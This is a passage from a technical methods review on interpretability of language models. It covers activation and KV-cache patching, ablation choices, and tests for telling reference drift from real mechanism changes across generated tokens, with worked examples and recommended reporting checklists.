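These controls are useful because they distinguish the effect of a correct state for this prompt from the effects of any correct state, any change of state and a new random sample. But they all test the patch from correct runs into false ones. New samples without a patch were correct only 10.4% of the time, so false or unclassifiable answers were already the usual outcome. Without a control for the patch from false runs into correct ones, it isn't clear how much of the 87.5% that patch caused.

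The 33.3% is uncertain too. For a single patch at layer 20 on the first generated token, the paper gives correction rates of 12.5%, 20.8%, 29.2% and 33.3% in different places, or 3 to 8 successes in 24 trials. The significance test against new samples uses the highest rate. Akarlar also reports that patching four steps in a row raises the rate from 12.5% to 33.3%, and concludes that correction needs sustained intervention. This evidence is weak because a single patch also reached 33.3% elsewhere in the paper.

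### Patching the cache

Generated tokens access the prompt only through its cached keys and values, so replacing these once affects every later step.

In *KV-Cache Patching*, Loos and Eberle (2026) compared fine-tuned models with their originals. They gave both models the same prompt, so the positions matched exactly, and had one model generate using the other's cache. They replaced the cache for all but the last prompt token, for the whole prompt, or for the prompt and all generated tokens.

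For some behaviours, such as always answering in German, the fine-tuned model's cache was enough to make the original model behave the same way. Skills such as extracting records mostly didn't transfer. A Qwen model fine-tuned on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 7.2% of the time, compared with 0% for the original. When the original used the fine-tuned model's cache for both the prompt and the generated text, it gave misaligned answers 4.8% of the time.

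Loos and Eberle also supplied a fixed text and extended the replaced part of the cache one token at a time. The effect jumped at a few positions, especially at tokens of the system prompt and chat template, including the last token of the prompt. Adding a single position to a patch can therefore change the result a lot, so an analyst should replace the same positions at every step being compared. Replacing the cache for all generated tokens breaks this rule because each step adds another position.

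In the landmark example, an analyst could replace the stored keys and values for "Colosseum" with those for "Eiffel Tower". The analyst would also need to replace the entries for "is in", because they already contain information about the landmark. The forced prefix "Paris," can then be treated in two ways. If the model processes it again with the replaced cache, the patch can influence later tokens through the states at these two positions. If the analyst keeps the old entries for the prefix, only the direct route from the prompt to the newest token changes. Comparing the two results shows how much of the landmark's influence passes through the internal states of the generated tokens while the text stays the same.

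A good test of the code is to replace the cache for the whole prompt in every layer and then process the prefix again, which should reproduce the clean run apart from rounding. To locate the effect, the analyst then replaces the cache for only some layers, heads or positions.

Cache patching also works for whole prompts of different lengths, because attention can use any number of keys. In models with rotary position embeddings, the stored keys usually include their position already, so the generated tokens must continue the numbering of the prompt that supplied the cache. If the prompts differ in length, the same generated tokens therefore have different position numbers in the two runs.

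### Choosing a corrupted run

1. Choose the continuation from the question. Use a forced continuation to measure what the prompt adds to the existing text, a free one to measure its total influence, and a shared prefix with one altered span to measure the model's use of its own words.
2. Replace the key tokens with similar ones of equal length that lead to a different, known answer. If no such replacement exists, draw one set of noise, save it for all steps, and repeat the whole analysis with several other draws.
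3. Generate the clean continuation once and save its tokens. For a free continuation, save the corrupted run's tokens as well.
4. At each compared step, record the score in both runs. With a forced continuation, also record the log-probability that the corrupted run gives to every supplied token. If the gap between the runs is close to zero, report the effect in logits instead of a recovery score.
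5. If the lengths differ, first look for other examples that match. Otherwise patch only tokens or spans with the same role in both runs, or replace the cache for the whole prompt. Padding and interpolation are the last resort, and padded runs should be scored before and after padding.
6. Patch the same components and the same kinds of positions at every step, in the same direction.
7. Repeat the patch with activations from an unrelated prompt and from another run with the same answer as the target run. Do this for each direction that the analysis reports.
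8. If the landmark's effect seems to fade or move to a generated token, fill in all four rows of the landmark table for that step. They separate the effect of the prompt from the effect of the words that the model has written since.

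## Matching averaged and resampled activations to token position

Patching from a corrupted run requires a second prompt matched to the first. Many analyses do without one by ablating a component, which means replacing its activation with a value that doesn't depend on the current input. During generation, that value often comes from reference answers that differ in length and wording.

The simplest replacement is zero. Mean ablation uses the component's average activation over a reference set of inputs, and resample ablation uses its activation on one other input. Patching from a corrupted run is resample ablation with a carefully chosen input. Optimal ablation, which *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) introduces, uses the constant that harms the model least:

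$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_x\big[L(x;\, A \leftarrow a)\big]$$

Here $L$ is the model's loss on input $x$ when $a$ replaces the output of component $A$, and gradient descent finds the constant. Values chosen independently of the input can't give a lower average loss than this constant, because the loss averaged over several values is never below the loss of the best one. Any extra loss under zero, mean or resample ablation therefore comes from inserting a misleading value, termed spoofing in the paper, rather than from the missing information.

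Zero is an arbitrary value for most components, so zeroing even an irrelevant one can leave later layers with a residual stream unlike any from training. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) found that zero ablation was too aggressive and that circuits needed more components to keep performing well.

Each replacement behaves differently at generated positions:

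| Replacement | Few reference answers reach the position | The position holds different content in each answer |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | The same vector as everywhere else | The same vector |
| Mean | An average over a few unusually long answers | A blend that may match no real activation |
| Resample | The same few activations, used repeatedly | An activation from a token with another role |
| Optimal constant | A value fitted to a few examples | A compromise between different predictions |

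### Pooled means and per-position means

Suppose a component outputs 1 at the first ten generated positions and 3 at the next ten, whatever the input. Its mean pooled over all positions is 2. If the score simply adds this output, the replacements change it as follows:

| Replacement | Change at early positions | Change at late positions |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | −1 | −3 |
| Pooled mean | +1 | −1 |
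| Mean for each position | 0 | 0 |
| Resample from the same position | 0 | 0 |
| Resample from a random position | 0 or +2 | 0 or −2 |

The component carries no information about the input at any position, but with the pooled mean it seems to matter everywhere and to reverse its effect halfway through the answer. The pooled mean also depends on the length of the reference answers. If they have 30 late positions instead of 10, the mean rises to 2.5, and the apparent effects become +1.5 and −0.5. A single optimised constant for all positions has the same problem.

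Real components can behave like this. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code with nearly all weights set to zero. Some of the activations they examined, especially in attention keys, grew continuously through the text so that the model would pay more attention to recent tokens. For such an activation, one mean for the whole text would be too high near the start and too low near the end.

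However, per-position means can hide something the model uses. Later layers might use the rise from 1 to 3 as a sign that the answer is nearly finished. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) describes a similar case in a tiny transformer that calculates the proportion of characters so far that are "x". A compiler produced its weights from a known program, so the correct circuit is not in doubt. The model uses one connection only for information about token positions. The connection counts as part of the circuit under zero ablation, which destroys that information, but not under resampling from another input, which leaves it intact. Whether the connection belongs in the circuit depends on whether working out the positions is part of the task.

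Replacing activations with the mean for their position would hide a component that switches on late in every answer. An analyst looking for a mechanism switch should therefore plot the per-position means before using them as replacements. If the means change across positions, inserting the early mean at a late position shows whether the change affects the output.

### Too few examples, or the wrong ones

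Suppose that all 100 reference answers reach the fifth token, 60 reach the twentieth, and three reach the eightieth. The mean activation at the eightieth token then comes from three long answers, which may also differ from the rest in subject or style.

The number of examples also affects how far the replacement moves the activation. For a component whose output varies between inputs with variance $\sigma^2$, the expected squared distance between its real output and the mean of $n$ other independent examples is

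$$\sigma^2\left(1 + \frac{1}{n}\right)$$

If we replace an activation with the mean of $n$ reference activations at the same token position, the expected squared distance between the original and the replacement is $(1 + 1/n)\,\sigma^2$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of activations at that position. This is $1.01\,\sigma^2$ with 100 examples, $1.33\,\sigma^2$ with three, and $2\,\sigma^2$ with one, when the mean is just a resampled value. The disturbance therefore grows as fewer reference answers are long enough to reach the position, and this alone can make a component seem to become more important late in an answer. If the reference set includes the answer under analysis, the replacement retains part of the original activation, and the expected squared distance is $(1 - 1/n)\,\sigma^2$, or $0.67\,\sigma^2$ with three examples.

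Software also needs a rule for positions that no reference input reaches. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) average each position over the inputs long enough to contain it. For positions beyond the longest input, they use the mean over all positions. This is reasonable for the short prompts they study, but during generation the replacement would switch from a per-position mean to a pooled one partway through an answer. In the example above, if the reference answers stop at 20 tokens, the replacement falls from 3 to 2 at the twenty-first token, and the component would appear to start mattering there.

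Even with plenty of examples, the same position can hold different kinds of token. Suppose another component outputs 4 at city names and 0 at commas, and the twelfth token is a city in half of the reference answers and a comma in the other half. The mean at that position is 2, so replacing the component's output with the mean changes it by 2 at either kind of token. Using separate means for cities and commas would leave the output unchanged. Patching between texts of different lengths has the same alignment problem.

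### How much the replacement changes published results

Miller and colleagues' study is earlier work on small models, but it tested these choices directly. They took a published circuit for the "John and Mary" task in GPT-2 small and measured its faithfulness, here the percentage of the full model's logit difference that remains when everything outside the circuit is ablated. The original test gave 87%. Several reasonable changes to the test altered the score:

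- Ablating individual connections (edges) instead of whole components (nodes) raised it substantially. With edges and separate token positions, which best matched the original hypothesis, the median was well over 100%.
- Resampling gave lower scores than means. The difference was statistically significant for nodes but not for edges.
- The score rose steadily with the number of prompts used to calculate the mean.
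- Calculating a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gave much higher scores than dividing the average logit differences.

Smaller disturbances may do less damage, which would explain why scores were higher with means than with resampling, and higher with larger reference sets. If so, a circuit's faithfulness could fall late in an answer just because fewer reference answers reach that point. Scores also varied widely between prompts, and a few were in the tens of thousands of percent.

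A resampled activation can also supply a wrong answer. In another of their tests, Pythia-2.8B had to recall which of three sports an athlete played. Replacing the whole model's activations with means gave an accuracy of about 33%, the rate for random guessing. Replacing them with activations from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport gave 0%, because these steered the model towards the other sport. During generation, an activation from another answer can likewise push the model towards that answer's next word.

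Newer evidence is more reassuring about broad conclusions. Li and Subramani found circuits for six tasks in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. They tested the circuits with zero ablation, then repeated the tests with mean ablation. For circuits of attention heads and MLPs, the accuracy drops under the two methods correlated at 0.97 in their main settings. For circuits of individual MLP neurons, the correlation was 0.86 or 0.80, depending on the attribution method used to find the circuits.

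The study also measured necessity, which is how much more accuracy falls after ablating the circuit than after ablating a random set of the same size, as a fraction of the original accuracy. Average necessity differed by at most 0.05 between zero and mean ablation. But for one set of neuron circuits in Llama-3.2-3B Instruct, necessity was 0.49 with zero ablation and 0.36 with mean ablation. A comparison between two generation steps is closer to that single result than to an average over five models. None of the tasks involved longer generated text, so the study doesn't show whether the two methods would still agree from step to step.

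In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) used the same set of attention heads throughout and varied only the replacement activations. They gave Pythia-410M a sequence of 200 Bs and Cs followed by 50 As, then asked it to choose between "various" and "successful", neither of which is correct. They measured how the logit difference between the two words changed when the number of Bs rose from 50 to 150, and searched for up to 12 heads responsible for the change.

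For these heads they compared eight combinations of replacements. One replacement in each combination removed the effect, using zeros, means or resampled values. The other tried to reproduce it, using activations from prompts with the opposite count. The search had aimed for heads that removed at least 85% of the effect and scored at least 0.70 on reproducing it, where 1 is a perfect match. The worst results across the eight combinations were:

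| Order of the symbols | Lowest share removed | Lowest reproduction score |
|---|---|---|
| Bs first | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Cs first | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| Alternating | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Random | 0.71 | 0.68 |

The heads kept a substantial effect under every replacement, though its size could fall below the target. The eight combinations amount to fewer distinct tests, because every order except the random one has only one possible sequence for each count. In those orders, the mean, a resampled example and a matched example from the opposite count are all the same vector, so the ways of reproducing the effect can be properly compared only in the random order. The experiment made all the replacements at the last position of the prompt, so it doesn't test how to match generated positions.

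The researchers measured how much ablation reduced the difference between two conditions, which suggests a useful measurement for generation. An analyst with a clean and a corrupted run can insert the same constant in both at each step and measure how much the gap shrinks. If the score were linear in the heads' outputs, any constant would give the same result, because it would enter both runs and cancel. In the example with outputs of 1 and 3, the reduction is zero whether the constant is 0, the pooled mean or the per-position mean. Real models aren't linear, so the choice of constant still matters, but probably less than it does for the raw score.

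### What paired patching misses

Gao and colleagues prefer mean ablation because paired patching can leave out necessary parts of a circuit. In one of their tasks, the model predicts whether `.add` or `+=` follows a variable name in Python, which depends on whether the variable is a set or a string. The model first copies the variable's name to the place where the code creates the set. At the end of the prompt, it uses the name to find that place and retrieve the type.

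Patching detects only differences between the two prompts. Because both prompts use the same variable name, it misses the components that copy the name. Gao and colleagues instead replace each node outside the circuit with its mean over the whole training distribution. This removes the name, so a circuit without the copying components fails. In their early experiments, patching made it easier to get good scores but produced less satisfactory circuits.

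The advantage comes more from the choice of reference inputs than from averaging. Resampling from a prompt with a different variable name would also reveal the copying, while a mean over the two prompts in a pair would miss it. Patching in a forced continuation can also miss components that carry information only about the generated prefix, because both runs share that prefix.

Gao and colleagues also cite three objections to replacing activations with their means: a mean can put the model in an unnatural state, it can affect performance unpredictably, and it removes variation the model may depend on. These objections come from the 2022 proposal for causal scrubbing, a stricter test of circuits that requires the model to work when any activation outside the circuit takes any value from its normal distribution, not just the mean.

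Gao and colleagues answer that an unnatural state matters only if the circuit depends on the ablated parts, and that it should usually hurt performance. Unpredictable effects should also make a circuit look worse more often than better. As a check on the missing variation, they ablated the circuit itself, and performance collapsed. They acknowledge that their circuits don't fully pass causal scrubbing, and that even its requirement about irrelevant activations was much harder to satisfy than mean ablation.

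This is a fairly good defence when the question is whether one circuit is good enough, because the errors mostly count against the circuit. It doesn't help much with comparisons between steps. If the mean is less natural at one step than at another, performance falls further at that step, and the difference looks like a change in the model.

### A procedure for generated text

1. Collect reference answers to prompts of the same type, and save their tokens and activations. Leave out the answer under analysis. Decide which information should vary between the prompts, since ablation will preserve everything they have in common.
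2. Label each generated token by its role, such as "city" or "country", and group the activations by role and step. If exact steps give very small groups, use bands of neighbouring steps.
3. Set a minimum number of different answers per group. Thirty is a reasonable start, because it keeps the $1/n$ term to about 3%, but components with rare, large activations need more. Repeated runs of an identical text count once.
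4. Use the same number of answers in every group, and where possible the same answers. If a group is too small, widen its band of steps or leave that comparison out. Don't fill the gap with a mean over all positions.
5. Ablate with the group mean, then repeat with resampled activations from the same group. For each resampled run, take the activations of all ablated components from one answer, so that they form a combination that really occurred. Average the score over at least a dozen such runs.
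6. Report both effects next to the group's size and mean activation. If components that do the same thing in every answer are part of the question, add a third result with zeros or with one constant for all steps.

For a model that writes a list of landmarks with their cities, the groups might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Role | Steps | Reference answers | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
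| City in sentence 1 | 4–8 | 180 | Choose 40 |
| City in sentence 2 | 15–22 | 95 | Choose the same 40 |
| City in sentence 3 | 27–38 | 40 | Use all |
| City in sentence 4 | 40–55 | 6 | Leave out |

Suppose replacing a head's activations with the group mean lowers the score by 0.5 in sentence 1 and 1.5 in sentence 3, while replacing them with resampled activations lowers it by 0.7 and 1.8. The effect grows with both replacements, so the choice between them doesn't explain the growth. If the resampled effects were 1.6 and 1.7 instead, the large increase would appear only with the mean, and the analyst shouldn't report it as a change in the head's importance.

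## Testing whether the reference or the mechanism changed

A prompt word's attribution can fall between an early and a late generated token because the reference changed, the model stopped using the word, the word now influences the output only through text the model has written, or different components took over. Six tests help distinguish these explanations. The first five check the attribution, and only the sixth, which intervenes on the model, can establish a mechanism switch.

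### Four constructed cases

The prompt word has the value $p$, and the generated words have the values $h_1$, $h_2$ and $h_3$, all equal to 1. The early score is $p \cdot h_1$. A growing reference sets the prompt word and all the words generated so far to 0, which makes two inputs at the early step and four at the late step. A matched reference sets only $p$ to 0 and holds the generated words fixed. The table also gives the score after an analyst changes $p$ to 0, with the generated text either kept or regenerated.

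| Score | Attribution to $p$, growing reference | Attribution to $p$, matched reference | $p = 0$, text kept | $p = 0$, text regenerated | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early: $p \cdot h_1$ | 1/2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Starting point |
| Late: $p \cdot h_1 \cdot h_2 \cdot h_3$ | 1/4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Reference drift |
| Late: $h_1 \cdot h_2 \cdot h_3$, all independent of $p$ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | The model no longer uses $p$ |
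| Late: $h_3$, copied from $p$ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | $p$ acts indirectly |

With the growing reference, the attribution falls in all three late cases. With the matched reference, it stays at 1 in the drift case, because the growing reference's fall from 1/2 to 1/4 comes only from sharing the credit for a product among more words. Neither reference separates the last two cases. If the text stays the same, $h_3$ remains 1 even if $p$ changes. If the model regenerates the text, it copies the new value of $p$ into $h_3$, and the score drops to 0.

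A zero under the matched reference doesn't prove that the model couldn't use the word, because a generated word may already be enough for the full score.

### Test 1: plot the scores

Plotting the score at the real input, the score at the reference and their difference at every step shows whether the total has changed, and whether the input or the reference changed it. For patching, the corresponding quantities are the clean and corrupted logit differences and the gap between them.

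If only the reference score moves, the next step is to find out why. A running mean moves it artificially, but in the French translation it moved because some words depended less on the prompt. Flat curves rule out a change in the total, but the total may still be divided differently, as in the drift case.

Steps with a small score difference need extra care. *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models* reports larger relative completeness errors at steps with the smallest score differences, although the absolute errors stayed about the same size. The paper's tolerance is therefore 0.005 plus 1% of the difference. A similar absolute allowance, scaled to the score in use, makes sense for autoregressive models too. The published check used 1,000 integration points, but the main analyses used only 12. Analysts should check completeness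 with the same number of points that produced the reported attributions.

For patching, *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026), a study of how vision-language models read values from bar charts, reports that no sample had a gap below 0.000001. That rules out division by zero, but larger gaps can still be small enough to inflate the recovery score, so the distribution of gaps is more informative. The study's score is useful for answers of several tokens because it is the log-probability of the whole original answer minus that of the whole counterfactual answer, with each answer's tokens supplied in turn.

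### Test 2: compare a growing and a matched reference

The test is to compute the attribution at both steps with each reference and compare the shifts. In the drift case, the shift is −1/4 with the growing reference and 0 with the matched one. If the shift disappears with the matched reference, there is no evidence that the model uses the prompt word differently. If it remains, the extra blanked positions do not fully explain it.

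In patching, a free continuation resembles the growing reference, and a forced continuation resembles the matched one.

Matching the reference doesn't help if the score is for a different word, so the target needs a similar comparison where possible. The diffusion study made one using a model that filled in the missing third sentence of a five-sentence story over 64 rounds. For 1,000 stories, the researchers correlated the total attribution to the surrounding sentences with how closely the model's finished sentence matched the original. When the target was whatever the model had filled in so far, the correlation started near zero and strengthened in later rounds. When the target was fixed as the original sentence, the correlation stayed between 0.19 and 0.24 at all 32 rounds they analysed, with no late rise.

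The researchers prefer the moving target. They suspect that a good infill resembles the original sentence, which would raise the correlation under the fixed target even if the model did not use the context more. They may be right, but a trend that depends on the choice of target is weak evidence that the model changed how it uses the context.

This is probably the closest published result to a direct measurement of drift. No study appears to have measured reference drift across the steps of an autoregressive model, so its typical size is unknown.

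### Test 3: repeat with several matched references

A shift that appears with only one matched reference may come from a peculiarity of that reference. For integrated gradients, the analyst could use a zero vector, the vocabulary mean and a few other prompts of the same length. For patching, they could replace the Eiffel Tower with several other landmarks. It is best to calculate the shift separately for each reference, because averaging the attributions first would hide any disagreement.

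*ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) measured how often such a choice changes a verdict. It tested whether the top 20% of tokens in an explanation preserved a model's prediction better than random sets of the same size, either deleting the remaining tokens or replacing them with tokens from other examples. In 5 of 28 combinations of model and dataset, switching between the two methods moved the result across the paper's threshold for positive evidence. For Llama 3.2, on a task of judging whether one sentence implies another, the explanation beat 86% of random sets under deletion but only 43% under replacement. For a Qwen model on the same task, both figures were about 77%.

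Basu and Chakraborty treat agreement between the two interventions as stronger evidence and the size of a disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. They checked this rule on only a few clear cases, such as explanations that picked "a" instead of "gorgeous" in a film review and failed under both interventions. The rule seems reasonable, but these cases don't show how reliable it is for subtler ones.

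Some disagreements between analyses come from differences in the calculation. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, suggest first confirming that both analyses explain the same score and the same kind of feature, then comparing their baselines and definitions of a missing feature, and finally estimating the numerical error with a larger computation. They count the methods as disagreeing only if all of these match. Here the references differ on purpose, so only the other items should match.

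### Test 4: lengthen the context

The prediction is further from the prompt at the late step than at the early one. Researchers can measure the effect of length alone by inserting irrelevant text before the early prediction until the context is as long as at the late step, while keeping the target the same and the inserted text fixed.

Suppose a word's attribution is 1.0 at the early step and 0.4 at the late step. If lengthening the early step lowers the attribution to 0.5, length could account for most of the fall. If it lowers the attribution only to 0.95, length explains very little.

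Position can strongly affect integrated gradients. In an example from *Jacobian Scopes* (2026), attributions from a zero baseline concentrated on the earliest tokens and fell roughly exponentially through the text, which obscured the decisive word, "Columbia". But Datta and colleagues found that later examples in a prompt generally scored higher, so the bias should be measured on the model and text being studied. Inserting the filler before the prompt word in one run and after it in another helps separate the effect of the word's place in the sequence from the effect of its distance to the prediction.

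Filler can also change the model's behaviour. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025), performance fell with input length even when the added text was only whitespace. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) shows that the kind of filler matters. These are the accuracies of Qwen2.5-1.5B on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, at 4,096 tokens:

| Filler | Accuracy |
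|---|---|
| None | 59.1% |
| Visible neutral text | 57.5% |
| Neutral text hidden from attention | 53.9% |
| Visible whitespace | 36.0% |

Hiding the filler leaves a long gap in the position numbers, and the model was never trained on such gaps. On a retrieval task with 32,000 tokens, accuracy fell by 46 percentage points when the filler was hidden but did not fall when it was left visible.

Ordinary neutral sentences therefore seem the best filler. The analyst should also check that the target's log-probability barely changes. If it falls substantially, the filler has affected the prediction, and the test no longer isolates the effect of length on the attribution.

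### Test 5: compare other continuations

One continuation can't show whether a shift comes from the step number, the content or the wording. Suppose the attribution to "Eiffel Tower" is lower when the model writes "Paris" at step 40 than at step 5. Among many sampled continuations, some may write "Paris" for the first time around step 40, while others repeat it. If the attribution is low only in the repeats, the model may be copying its own text. If it is low in both groups, length is a likelier explanation.

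Cho, Roh and Kim (2026) show in *Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms* that answers to the same prompt can have similar meanings but quite different attribution profiles, which measure how strongly internal features at the prompt positions affected the answer's tokens. They sampled 500 answers from Qwen3-8B to each of 300 ambiguous questions and described each answer by its meaning and its attribution profile. Groups of answers that were clearly separated by meaning could be poorly separated by attribution, and vice versa.

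This variation gives a baseline for judging shifts between steps. If two paraphrases differ as much at the same step as one continuation does between steps, the shift is not evidence of a switch in mechanism. Cho and colleagues' profiles can't be used to compare steps, because they average over all the tokens in an answer. Answers with different wording also have different targets, so the groups need not use different mechanisms. Cho and colleagues tested this further by steering (adding a direction to the model's activations), and report that directions taken from a group could influence the model's preference for that group's answers.

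The comparison should include several prompts, because all continuations of one prompt share whatever is unusual about it.

### Test 6: intervene, re-score and regenerate

After changing the prompt word or patching a component, a researcher can measure the effect in two ways, first by re-scoring the original text and then by letting the model regenerate it. The two measurements test different things, as Nguyen points out, and they differ in the same way as forced and free continuations. In the constructed cases, only regeneration distinguishes a word that the model no longer uses from one that acts indirectly. Walker and Ewetz's graph method, CAGE, can suggest an indirect route, but changing the prompt tests whether the influence is real.

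Regenerated runs soon become hard to compare step by step. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) removed the action that a web-browsing agent had chosen and let the agent continue. One step later, the agent chose the same action in the original and altered runs in only 28% of pairs. The pages it reached in the two runs had a word overlap of 0.52, where 1 means identical vocabulary. The paper concluded that one run's internal states could not be meaningfully swapped with the other's from step 2 onwards. Only 38% of the removals produced the false output needed for a contrast.

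Comparing outcomes after regeneration, such as whether the answer still names Paris, is therefore safer than comparing activations at step 40. If the model samples its tokens, the analyst also needs several regenerations without the intervention, because sampling alone can change the answer.

Changing the prompt can't establish a mechanism switch. Suppose the score is $p$ at both steps, but attention head A carries $p$ to the output at the early step and head B does so at the late step. The attribution to $p$ is 1 throughout, and setting $p$ to 0 always lowers the score to 0. The switch becomes visible only when the analyst replaces the heads' outputs with those from a corrupted run in which $p$ is 0:

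| Replaced output | Early score | Late score |
|---|---|---|
| Head A | 0 | 1 |
| Head B | 1 | 0 |
| Both heads | 0 | 0 |

This crossed pattern is stronger evidence than a fall in one head's effect, which could come from a smaller gap between the runs. It should appear with more than one corrupted prompt, because a head seems to have no effect when its clean and corrupted outputs are the same. Replacing both heads together also helps detect when one compensates for the other.

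Patching random tokens as a control helps in judging small effects. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) swapped activations between runs with different prompts, matching positions by their place in the response because the prompts could differ in length. Swapping activations at both the question and filler tokens, such as line breaks, recovered 16% of the difference in output for one model and 19% for another. Across the paper's experiments, the recovery was about 2.3 to 8.1 times as large as from patching the same number of random tokens. An analyst comparing steps should run this control at each one, because its effect may also change as the text grows.

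### The objection that no reference is neutral

All six tests seem to depend on separating the reference from the model, but there may be no correct reference. A neutral output isn't enough to show that a reference is correct. *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) notes that baselines can all be neutral for a network and still give very different attributions. Martino and Tschiatschek describe even their uniform prediction as one problem-dependent way to represent a lack of evidence.

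Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, found a similar problem in tests of attribution methods for images. They deleted the pixels that each method ranked highest, and the best-scoring method depended on what replaced those pixels. They proved that this can happen even in a linear model, where integrated gradients is among the best methods if zeros replace the pixels and the plain gradient is among the best if the test adds uniform noise. No existing replacement they tested both removed the information and kept the image similar to normal ones. Their own replacement, which they optimised for each model, improved this trade-off.

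The objection also applies to dividing a shift into a part due to the reference and a part due to the model. Suppose the score is $p$ at the early step and $p^2$ at the late step, with $p = 1$, while the baseline moves from 0 to 0.5. With only one input, the attribution is the score at 1 minus the score at the baseline, so it falls from 1 to 0.75. The division of this fall depends on the order of the changes:

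| Order | Due to the reference | Due to the score function |
|---|---|---|
| Change the reference first | −0.50 | +0.25 |
| Change the function first | −0.25 | 0 |

Both rows add up to −0.25, so neither is the only correct division. An analyst who reports what percentage of a shift is "reference drift" should also state the order.

A matched reference avoids this calculation by keeping the comparison the same at both steps, but the result still applies only to that comparison. For example, in the sentence "The Eiffel Tower is in France, in the city of Paris", the landmark should affect the prediction of "France" if the corrupted prompt names the Colosseum. If it instead names Notre-Dame de la Garde, a church in Marseille, the country stays the same, so the landmark may have almost no effect at "France" and a large one at "Paris". The landmark then seems to start mattering only at the city,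 but both results can be correct. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) makes the same point about patching in general, that the corrupted prompt "essentially defines the task".

Sarpong and Commey accept that "there is no assumption-free feature-attribution method". They consider dependence on a baseline a failure only when researchers leave the baseline unstated or present the result as the one true attribution. This standard is sensible for attributions, but a claim that the mechanism changed needs more support because it concerns what happens inside the model and not just one comparison.

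Agreement across references makes it less likely that a shift comes from one unusual reference, but it can't rule out a flaw that they all share. In the drift case, suppose the growing reference sets each of the $n$ inputs to $b$ instead of 0. The attribution to $p$ is then

$$\int_b^1 u^{\,n-1}\,du = \frac{1 - b^n}{n}$$

The attribution to $p$ falls from 0.50 at two inputs to 0.25 at four with the reference $b = 0$, and from 0.375 to 0.234 with $b = 0.5$, although $p$ matters as much as before. If we hold the generated words fixed, the attribution stays at 1 for $b = 0$ and at 0.5 for $b = 0.5$.

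Well-matched references can agree without showing whether the mechanism changed. They all give $p$ an attribution of 0 both when the model no longer uses it and when its influence is indirect, and they also miss the change from head A to head B. Disagreement doesn't disprove a switch, since one corrupted prompt may change information that another leaves the same. When references disagree, the analyst should limit the claim to the kind of prompt change that reveals the effect.

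### What a report must contain

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for attribution studies. It covers the model and score, the features, the baseline, the definition of a missing feature, the integration path, the method's formal properties, numerical error, sanity checks, tests of the explanation and known weaknesses. One suggested sanity check is to randomise the model's weights and see whether the attribution changes. The checklist isn't an established standard, and it was not designed for circuit analysis or for comparing steps in generated text. A report of a shift between generated tokens should contain:

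1. The model, the decoding settings and the saved tokens of every run.
2. The target and score at each step, and which tokens are eligible or held fixed.
3. The reference at every position, including the generated ones, and any change in it between steps.
4. The scores at the input and the reference, before any division. For patching, this means the clean, corrupted and patched scores.
5. The number of integration points and the completeness residual at each step, or the distribution of gaps for patching.
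6. The patched components and positions, the direction of the patch and the type of continuation.
7. Any scaling of the attributions and the treatment of negative values.
8. The shift under every reference tried, including those that disagreed.
9. The result of lengthening the context, with the filler text and its effect on the target's log-probability.
10. The number of prompts and continuations, how the analyst chose them, and how many showed the shift.
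11. The effects of interventions on both the original and the regenerated text, with random controls.

The comparison should be stated in the claim itself. In the invented landmark example, an adequate claim would be "Replacing 'Eiffel Tower' with 'Colosseum' lowers the France–Italy logit difference by 0.5 if the generated text stays the same, and by 10 if the model rewrites it." Those numbers would not support the claim "The model stops using the landmark after naming the city."

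## Reading published evidence of changes across positions

Three studies from 2026 help answer whether a model's mechanism changes with position. Cho and colleagues followed attributions through generated answers. Rai and colleagues compared circuits for prompts that differ in where the needed fact appears. A third team tested whether circuits with different edges work differently.

### Attribution at each token of an answer

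Cho and colleagues average attributions over each answer in their main experiments, but an appendix gives token-by-token attributions for Qwen3-4B. The prompts are ambiguous questions from the public dataset AmbigQA.

The attributions go to features inside the MLPs. To obtain these features, the researchers use transcoders, separately trained networks that imitate an MLP with a large set of features, few of which are active at once. If feature $j$ has activation $h_j$, its attribution for the generated token $y_t$ is

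$$A_{j \to y_t} = h_j\,\frac{\partial \tilde{\ell}_{y_t}}{\partial h_j}$$

where $\tilde{\ell}_{y_t}$ is the token's logit minus the average logit over the vocabulary. Subtracting the average cancels any shift common to all logits. As in attribution patching, the product is a linear estimate, here of how much the logit would fall if the feature's activation dropped to zero.

The first analysis covered only features in the prompt. Their total attribution (the sum of absolute values) was largest at the first one or two generated tokens and then declined gradually. At position 31 it was still more than half its peak, so the prompt kept a substantial direct influence.

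Cho and colleagues then compared the attributions of pairs of tokens by Jaccard overlap and L1 distance, using 100 sampled answers for each of 150 prompts. The Jaccard overlap takes each token's 100 largest features and divides the number in both lists by the number in either, so two lists that share 67 features have an overlap of about 0.5. The L1 distance is the sum of the absolute differences between the attributions. Nearby tokens in an answer had more similar attributions than tokens paired with ones from a random other answer to the same prompt. This difference disappeared at a gap of about 10 tokens when measured by Jaccard overlap and about 13 when measured by L1 distance. Cho and colleagues conclude that the patterns become "substantially reconfigured" over longer spans.

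Finally, they made the generated history eligible too and recomputed the attributions for each target token. This run used five answers for each of 40 prompts, covered up to 32 target positions and kept at most 512 features. The prompt had more of the attribution than the history at early and middle positions. The history caught up around position 25, and by position 30 it had about 55%. Nguyen's lower figure of 29% for the generated prefix came from answers of at most 16 tokens, so the two results needn't conflict.

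### What could produce these trends without a switch

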